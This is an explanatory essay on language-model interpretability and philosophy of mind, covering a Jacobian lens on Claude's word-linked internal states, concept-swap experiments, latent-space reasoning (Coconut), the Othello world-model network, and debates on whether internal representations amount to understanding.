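Those states could still be put into words, because "photosynthesis" is a word even if it isn't a token. The comparison between the J-space and everything outside it has a similar limitation, because it used problems whose missing step was something with a name, such as China. It shows that the word-linked part of a state accounts for most of the state's effect when a suitable word exists, but not what happens when there isn't one.

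When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words, and the researchers leave both possibilities open.

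A better test of whether the model reasons in a word-like form would use steps that are hard to name, such as the shape left over when one irregular piece is cut from another. The researchers could find the relevant states without the lens, as they did for China, and change them while holding the J-space fixed. If the answer still changed, some of the model's deliberate reasoning would not depend on verbalizable states.

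#### A list is not a sentence

Even a complete list of concepts would leave out how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these are related. A list of "John", "loves" and "Mary" could come from the thought that John loves Mary or the thought that Mary loves John. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, suggest in their commentary that the model may have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Neither would match the token "dog" exactly.

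The lens therefore gives little evidence for or against a language of thought inside the model. Two of the properties Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider language-like are having parts that keep their identity in different roles and applying predicates to subjects. The swaps offer some support for the first, since the same change from France to China gave the correct new capital, language and continent. The lens can't show the second because its output is a list of words. The model must somehow keep track of who did what, since it can answer questions about it, but the lens doesn't show how.

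Gurnee and colleagues think word-linked states may have a special place in language models. They suggest this is because a language model can only produce tokens, so it is convenient for its intermediate results to be in a form close to tokens. People also reach, walk and draw, and their thinking includes images and planned movements. If this explanation is right, a model that also produces pictures might develop states of the same kind that are linked to visual features instead of words. Researchers could test this prediction, but they would need a lens that reads activations out as pictures.

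### How far others accept the findings

The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, the idea that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, describe the discovery of something similar in a language model as a landmark. They also note important differences. For example, the model has no body, and it has no lasting episodic memory because a conversation does not change its connections.

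Butlin and his co-authors are more cautious about the workspace. They accept that some states in the model, unlike most, are available for report and flexible reasoning, but they doubt that these states form a single system. The states might instead become available by separate routes, some because they are useful in arithmetic, say, and others in writing stories. The lens would still group them together, because it picks out anything that tends to influence later words.

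Nanda leaves the comparison with consciousness aside. He is convinced that the model has a working memory for intermediate results, and regards the lens as a useful but rough way of reading it. He does not expect the memory's contents to match the model's vocabulary one for one. For instance, a model that splits numbers into digits probably still has a state for twenty-two.

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. The results were mixed:

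| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports it is thinking of | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Problems with an unspoken step, such as the spider | Unconvincing, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step |
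| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda suggests that mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The result for unspoken steps is still a concern, since those swaps provide much of the evidence that the states do any reasoning. In Qwen, the "France" swap may have worked only because the direction for "France" resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the problems Qwen could solve were too easy, and he finds the evidence from Claude persuasive because the two swaps worked at different depths there.

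Qwen's vocabulary also includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. His team found that on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, the lens often gave Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean?" Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model more likely to miss a joke. For example, when given a pun about boiled eggs being hard to beat, it listed their health benefits. These results are preliminary, and pushing on activations can disrupt a model in unintended ways. But if Claude has a similar state for puzzling over a sentence, the lens might miss it only because no single English token expresses it.

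### Reasoning without writing the steps down

When a language model writes out intermediate steps, a practice called *chain of thought*, it has to put each step into words. Only the chosen token's list of numbers goes back in at the bottom of the network. Later layers can still use the earlier activations, but the first layers start again from the token.

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. During the reasoning stage, their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the model's final activation back in as the next input instead of picking a token. It repeats this several times, and then the model answers in words.

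A model has to learn to use such inputs. Hao and colleagues began with problems that had written solutions and trained the model in stages, replacing first one written step with continuous states, then two, and so on. They trained it only to get the remaining steps and the answer right, without specifying what the states should contain.

The possible advantage is that a state need not stand for a single word. GPT-2, the small model Hao and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most about 16 bits of information (2¹⁶ is 65,536). A list of several hundred numbers can convey far more. Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step can state only one. This would be an unusually clear case of non-verbal thinking, because the state replaces a sentence and need not correspond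 to any.

They tested the method on school mathematics and on puzzles about invented categories, in which the model had to follow a chain of statements such as "every A is a B" and avoid many dead ends. They also trained a control in the same stages, but replaced every continuous state with the same blank token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What came between question and answer | School mathematics | Invented categories |
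|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous states | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Identical blank tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On the puzzles, continuous states did much better than written steps, but so did the blank tokens, which carry no information about the puzzle. Feeding the activation back therefore seems to have contributed almost nothing to the improvement, which came from the staged training and perhaps the extra rounds of computation. In mathematics, the continuous states helped, but written steps helped more.

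The control shows that the reasoning need not have been in the states to which Hao and colleagues attributed it. It does not show that the model solved the puzzles in words, because the model still computes activations at every layer while it processes a blank token, and those activations can hold intermediate results.

Comparing scores can only suggest what the states do, and testing their causal role requires changing them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, released at the end of 2025, disturbed the continuous states in models trained with Coconut and the written steps in models that reason in text. The answers depended much less on the continuous states than on the written steps. The Coconut models also tended to exploit accidental patterns in the test questions. The paper concludes that the states work more like placeholders than like steps in an argument.

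That is a reasonable conclusion about those models, but disturbing a state can leave the answer unchanged for other reasons. If the model keeps the same intermediate result in two places, damaging one may change nothing. A swap like the one from spider to ant would be more informative. Suppose a model has to work out (4 + 17) × 2 and (5 + 25) × 2. If the first continuous state in each problem carries the sum in brackets, then putting the state from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 60. If the answer stays at 42, the state probably doesn't carry the sum. Any other answer would show only that the swap had disrupted something.

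The Jacobian lens may be of limited use with such models. Nanda thinks that extensive training in continuous reasoning might move a model's states away from directions that correspond to human language, though he is unsure how far. If the lens showed no relevant words in a model's continuous states, and swapping those states between problems still changed the answers as predicted, that would be better evidence of reasoning in a form unlike words than anything the lens has shown in Claude.

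## Whether wordless internal states show representation or understanding

When Claude kept its lines to a regular length, it relied on a state that the Jacobian lens could not put into words. Findings like this make the following argument tempting:

1. The model has internal states that are not words.
2. Those states represent things, such as spiders, countries and the length of a line.
3. Whatever represents things in this way understands them.
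4. Therefore the model understands them.

The first premise is true but shows very little, since a calculator also has internal states that are not words. The argument depends on whether the states represent anything and whether representing something is enough to understand it.

### What it takes for a network to represent something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

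Carrying information means reducing uncertainty. Suppose the subjects of sentences are singular half the time. Someone who has not seen a sentence is then uncertain by one bit. If the activations always leave them 90% sure of the answer, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The information that the activations *h* carry about the property *Z* is the difference:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

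Carrying information is an easy condition to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that smoke carries information about fire, and that if representing required only carrying information, nothing special would stop language models from representing the world. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. Representations can be false, so on this view they must involve more than carrying information.

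#### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers usually test for information in a network by training a *probe*, a small program that predicts a property from the network's activations, and then trying it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) warns that it is less clear what else this shows.

Suppose the earlier layers of the toy model that completed "The river lies" also compute a third number, which is 1 if the text mentions a river and 0 if it does not, but every token's weight for that number is zero. A probe could read the number perfectly, even though it never affects the next word because the model always multiplies it by zero.

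To find out whether a network uses some information, Harding suggests removing it from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking that the output gets worse in the expected way. After "The man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not show this. Researchers also need to check that the removal has not damaged other information, such as which words belong together, since that could produce the same errors.

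Harding's test for misrepresentation checks whether changing a model's activations corrects its error. For example, a model might wrongly reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers can change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original activations probably misrepresented the word.

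Yetman (2025), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, leaves out the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and objects that tying representation to one task at a time makes claims about it less general. This objection is reasonable, because a state that represents France should be useful for more than one question. But without some possibility of error, it is hard to say how representing a thing differs from being affected by it.

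#### Tree rings and thermostats

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to do anything, so they fail the second condition.

Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the air cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The strip carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses that information. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermostat, the switch stays open and the room gets cold. The strip is responding to the air heated by the lamp, which is warmer than the rest of the room. Since the strip's function is to keep the room warm, we can reasonably call this an error. So the thermostat seems to meet all three conditions.

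William Ramsey would take this as a reason to require more of a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that calling a state a representation should help explain what the system does, a requirement he calls the "job description challenge". According to Grush's (2008) review of the book, Ramsey thinks detectors usually fail it. We can describe the thermostat's strip as a link in a chain of causes, from cold air to a closed switch, without needing to call it a representation. If every such link were a representation, immune responses would represent diseases. Dretske's answer was that a detector represents something only if a system uses it to produce behaviour. Ramsey was not persuaded, and one might agree with him because the thermostat does use its strip to close the switch, yet we can still describe the strip as just a link in a chain of causes.

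Other philosophers have suggested what the strip lacks. Shea holds that representational explanations typically appeal to internal states that have a useful relation to the world, such as correlation, and that interact to perform some function. A single strip has no other states to interact with. Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The strip can only close one switch, whereas someone who believes the room is cold might light a fire, put on a jumper or complain to the landlord.

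### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A black disc may therefore be white a few moves later, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used in language models on 20 million computer-generated games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "C5", and the network was never given the board or the rules. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the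 possible games. When tested on games that did open with C5, this network preferred an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

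| Network | Linear probe | More flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on computer-generated games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network shows that a network can contain information it does not use. A probe that always predicted "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time, so these probes recovered a fair amount of information about the board, even though the network could hardly produce a legal move. Random weights scramble the information about past moves but do not destroy all of it.

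To test whether the trained network used its information about the board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

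These results are persuasive because the researchers trained the probe to read discs, not to predict moves. In the toy model, the activation (2, 1) might have meant only that "north" was the likely next word. If the Othello network's states had likewise meant only that D6 was a likely next move, changing one disc in them would not have produced the right set of moves for a new board, let alone for a board that could not occur in a legal game.

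#### What later studies changed

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form, because linear probes did so badly. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than directly recording whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" read the board almost perfectly.

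The reason the earlier probes failed is easy to see in numbers. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour in all four cases, even from activations that contain both numbers. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have described the information differently from the way the network does.

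Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to larger and more recent models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They found strikingly similar board representations in these models, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Nanda and colleagues found that their network seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves of a game, and suggested that simpler rules of thumb may be enough when few squares are left. So the network represents the board, but it doesn't always use that representation to choose a move.

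#### Whether the board states meet the conditions

The board states carry information, and changing them changes the network's moves as expected. They can also be false, since Li and colleagues planted false boards and the network acted on them. This test is a little artificial because the researchers introduced the errors. A better one would use the network's own mistakes. A version trained on four-fifths of about 140,500 human championship games preferred an illegal move 5.17% of the time. If correcting one square in its board state led it to prefer a legal move in some of these cases, the network would have been misrepresenting that square without anyone having planted the error.

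The states also meet the stricter requirements better than the thermostat does. Each square's state can combine with those of other squares to influence many different moves. In the network trained on random games, changing a square's state affected the prediction mainly if that square helped make the predicted move legal. In the network trained on championship games, distant squares also mattered, as they do to good players.

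Ramsey thought that internal models, which a system can use to work out what would happen, meet his challenge, but he expected to find them in traditional computer programs, not neural networks. Grush objected that internal models are not tied to one type of machine. The Othello network supports Grush. Treating its internal states as a board let researchers predict what it would do in positions that could not have occurred in training, and a list of its multiplications would not have suggested those predictions.

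Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so a plot of them looks roughly like the board. They admit that nobody has shown that the network uses this layout. Li and colleagues also found a fainter, jumbled version of it when they probed an untrained network, so the layout is weaker evidence than the interventions.

At least some wordless states in some networks therefore represent things. Researchers have to show this for each state separately, since another state in the same network may carry information that the network doesn't use.

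### Understanding as an ability

Wittgenstein discusses understanding in sections 143 to 155 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. In one example, a person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and someone watching suddenly says he can go on. He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may have thought nothing in particular and just continued with 41.

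Wittgenstein argues that none of these occurrences is the understanding. The formula could come into someone's head without his knowing how to use it. "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all," Wittgenstein writes. He tells us to ask instead in what circumstances we say that someone can go on. These include what the person has learned and, above all, what he does with later examples, though nobody can say exactly how many he must get right.

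In section 149, Wittgenstein says that if we call knowing the alphabet a state of some apparatus in the brain, we ought to have two separate ways of detecting that state, one from what the person does and the other from knowing how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Nobody knew how such an apparatus in the brain was built, but researchers do know something about how neural networks are built.

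On this account, the evidence that the Othello network understands which moves are legal is that it produces legal moves in games unlike those it trained on. Its internal representation of the board is not part of that understanding. If a network represented the board perfectly but still produced illegal moves, we would have no reason to say it understood the rules.

An old objection is that behaviour can mislead. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. It would behave like someone who understands while only consulting a list. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that no such list could cover everything a person can do, and that people would eventually ask something its makers had not foreseen. That is true of any list anyone could build, but testers can only try a limited number of questions,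 so they might not find one that the list leaves out. Internal evidence can show them that the system works from a list, and therefore that it will fail on questions the list doesn't cover.

### Understanding as internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, an idea they trace partly to section 122 of the *Investigations*, and they look for it in how a network organises what it has learned. They distinguish three varieties. *Conceptual understanding* links many appearances of one thing through a single internal state. For example, researchers found a state in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When they forced this state to ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such states into facts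 and keeps them up to date, as the Othello network does with its board. *Principled understanding* replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them.

#### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Their main example of principled understanding comes from another study by Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

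The researchers worked out how it did this. The network treats each number as a rotation, adds rotations using the standard formulas for sines and cosines, and gives every possible answer *c* a score that is roughly

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where each *k* is a different speed of rotation. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, gets the highest possible value, 1, at every speed. A single speed would not be reliable. At *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 gets 0.998. At *k* = 2, the wrong answer 70 also gets 0.998, but *k* = 1 gives it almost −1, which cancels this out. The network uses five speeds, and only the right answer scores well at all of them.

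Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different times during training and found that it had built this procedure before its answers to new sums became accurate. Its memorised answers were still interfering, and accuracy rose as training removed them. For a while, the network had the right organisation without the ability. Beckmann and Queloz's account suggests that it had begun to understand, whereas on Wittgenstein's account it could not yet go on. A teacher might side with either, because a pupil who has grasped the method but keeps blurting out remembered answers has something that a pupil who has only memorised the answers lacks, even though both would fail a test on new sums.

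#### Whether organisation is enough

Beckmann and Queloz say the clock network functionally meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, since it uses true principles to unify many facts and applies them to new cases. This seems too generous, because a pocket calculator also adds by a compact procedure that works for numbers it has never been given, and few people would say it understands addition.

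They could answer that the network discovered its procedure, while engineers gave the calculator its own. But if someone copied the finished network onto a new machine, the copy would have discovered nothing, and it would be odd if only the original understood. A better explanation is that both can do so little with the principle. A child who understands clocks can say what would change if the day had ten hours, or notice that days of the week work the same way. The clock network can only add on a clock with 113 hours. Beckmann and Queloz recognise part of this problem by distinguishing "crystallized" understanding, which stays fixed after training, from "fluid" understanding, which involves finding new principles for new problems.

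Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an objection about climate models. A researcher with the right background knowledge could detect jet streams in a climate model's calculations, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that the Othello network's internal board is different because linear probes can read it, its layout resembles the real board, and it affects what the network does. These are good reasons to think that the network represents the board, but weaker reasons to think that it understands the game. An ordinary weather program also stores wind speeds as readable numbers, arranges them in a grid that matches the earth's surface, and uses them to produce its forecasts. It represents the wind, sometimes wrongly, but doesn't seem to understand the weather.

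So a system can represent something without understanding it, at least in the usual sense of "understand". Its internal organisation is better evidence of how far an ability extends than of understanding. The Othello network relies on simpler rules late in the game, so a user who knew this could expect different mistakes there. Beckmann and Queloz stress that one model can combine principled procedures with shallow shortcuts, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59 in two ways at once.

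### Understanding and connection to the world

Another objection is that a network's states may have structure without being about anything outside the network. The Othello network was trained on lists of moves that a computer generated at random, without any physical discs. The lists would have been identical if two children had played the same games with coins on a tablecloth. So although the network's states match the structure of a game, nothing in that structure makes them about discs rather than coins.

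Searle gave the best-known argument of this general sort in 1980. He imagines himself in a room where people pass him questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he follows an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to pass back, and the people outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, so a computer does not understand Chinese just by running a program.

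Critics replied that the man is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word. But a person who had memorised it might contain a system that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, just as Claude contains a state for line length that it does not report. Other critics proposed putting the room inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that this would not help, because the cameras would only send in more symbols. He thought that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. By this standard, finding a representation of a board inside a network is no evidence of understanding, and it is unclear what evidence of understanding could be found inside a computer.

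Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued more specifically that a system trained only on the *form* of language has no way to learn its *meaning*, which they take to be the relation between words and what people use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. Its replies are convincing until the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help.

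On the account in "Climbing towards NLU", connecting words with things a system perceives or acts on would be evidence of understanding. A model that had read thousands of accounts of people fighting off bears might still give excellent advice to the woman in the paper's example, who is being chased by a bear. That would not refute the paper's claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone, but it would show that a system can get useful information about bears from text alone.

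#### Whether training can supply the connection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models have the connection to the world that matters most, and that a model's history can provide it. They accept that replacing symbols with lists of numbers does not, since numbers, like words, can end up defined only by one another. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. Training likewise keeps the states that lead to good results, so a state can acquire the function of tracking something, and it is in error when it fails to.

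The results must depend on the world, not only on which word comes next. Harding explains that Mollo and Millière therefore give a large role to later training, in which people rate a model's answers. If raters reward a model for giving the right capital of Hungary, its state for Budapest persists partly because it helps the model get facts about Budapest right. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière think some models can meet this requirement in limited areas even without ratings, and they leave open whether any of these models understands language.

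This is a plausible account of how a state could be about Budapest, but it makes the connection hold only in some cases. Raters can only reward answers they believe, and they may prefer one that sounds right. If training kept a state because it pleased people, its function might be to track what people like to hear. To apply the account, researchers would need to know what a state was rewarded for, which is harder to find out than what it does now.

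Harding also mentions a proposal by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) that a model's words can refer to things because the model belongs to a community of people who use them. Someone who has only heard the name "Budapest" in passing can ask where Budapest is, and the question is about the city. This would make it easy for a model's words to be about something. But that person understands almost nothing about Budapest, so this kind of reference is also not enough for understanding.

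### Whether a system trained on words has only words

Critics of language models sometimes run an argument in the opposite direction:

1. A language model learns only from words.
2. A system that learns only from words contains nothing but information about which words go with which.
3. Understanding requires more than that.
4. Therefore a language model cannot understand.

The first premise, that models learn only from text, is no longer true of many models. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, also learned from images, which is why its Golden Gate Bridge state responded to pictures. But many other models do learn only from text, so the rest of the argument is still worth answering.

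The Othello network is a counterexample to the second premise. It learned only from the names of moves, but it developed internal states that track whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, which its training data never stated. A system can represent more than the data it learns from, just as an astronomer who sees only points of light can think about more than points of light. A network that has to predict a sequence may do best by keeping track of whatever produces it.

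But the example does not show that text always contains enough for this. In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole position, so the network could in principle work out every square. A message about a bear leaves out nearly everything about the bear. Some facts about the world, such as how a stick feels when it is about to snap, may be impossible to recover from any amount of text. Othello also has only 64 squares, each with three possible states, and its rules never change.

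The wordless states do not refute Searle or Davidson either, because neither claimed that machines contain only words. Davidson's conditions on belief require a history of dealing with other speakers and a shared world, and inspecting a network's activations would not show whether it met them. One can still argue against understanding in networks by claiming that it requires a connection to the world, or some other property, that learning from text doesn't provide. That might be right, but it needs support beyond the fact that the network has only ever seen words.

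### From human brains to language models

A related argument starts from the evidence that people can reason without much language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald et al., 2024) distinguishes *formal* competence, which is following the rules of a language, from *functional* competence, which is using language to get things done. Choosing "are" over "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" requires formal competence. Telling someone where to look for the keys, given what they have just said, also requires reasoning and knowledge of the situation. The two kinds of competence are largely separate in the brain, and the paper found a similar contrast in language models, which had become very good at the formal kind but were inconsistent at the functional kind.

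They rightly warn that fluency need not bring good reasoning. People often judge how well someone thinks by how well they talk, and men such as S.A. and G.S., who reason with hardly any language, show that this can go wrong. However, the worry about models is that they have language but hardly reason, so a closer human comparison is with people who keep their language when their reasoning is impaired.

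Even those cases show only that the two abilities can be separate in people, not that they are separate in a particular model, which learned both from the same text by the same method. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about the brain. Adults might use separate brain areas for language and reasoning even if the two did not develop separately, and language might influence thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia do not measure. *Large Language Models* (2023) remarks that the distinction can still be useful for describing what a system does well or badly, whether or not it matches a division in the brain.

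Models have since improved a great deal at reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz describe ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test whether a system can find a new rule from a few examples after training. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's page "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026). This result makes the claim that models master form but not function look out of date, at least as a general description. It does not contradict the reasoning behind the claim, because Mahowald and colleagues had noted that functional skills often needed something beyond training in predicting words, and developers have since added a lot of other training.

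*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Michael Hanna and colleagues, 2025) examines whether form and function are separate inside models. The study identified the parts of five models used to perform ten tasks, some formal and some functional. The parts used for formal tasks overlapped little with those used for functional tasks. But the parts used for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the study did not find a single language network like the one in the brain. There were still some signs of a division, since the parts that solved one formal task were better at solving other formal tasks than at solving functional ones.

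In experiments on Claude, deleting the J-space left the model's grammar intact but removed much of its reasoning, so fluent writing evidently needs less of the model than reasoning does. Even a model that can reason well can therefore sound the same when it is reasoning badly or hardly at all, and a reader who sees only the text may be unable to tell.
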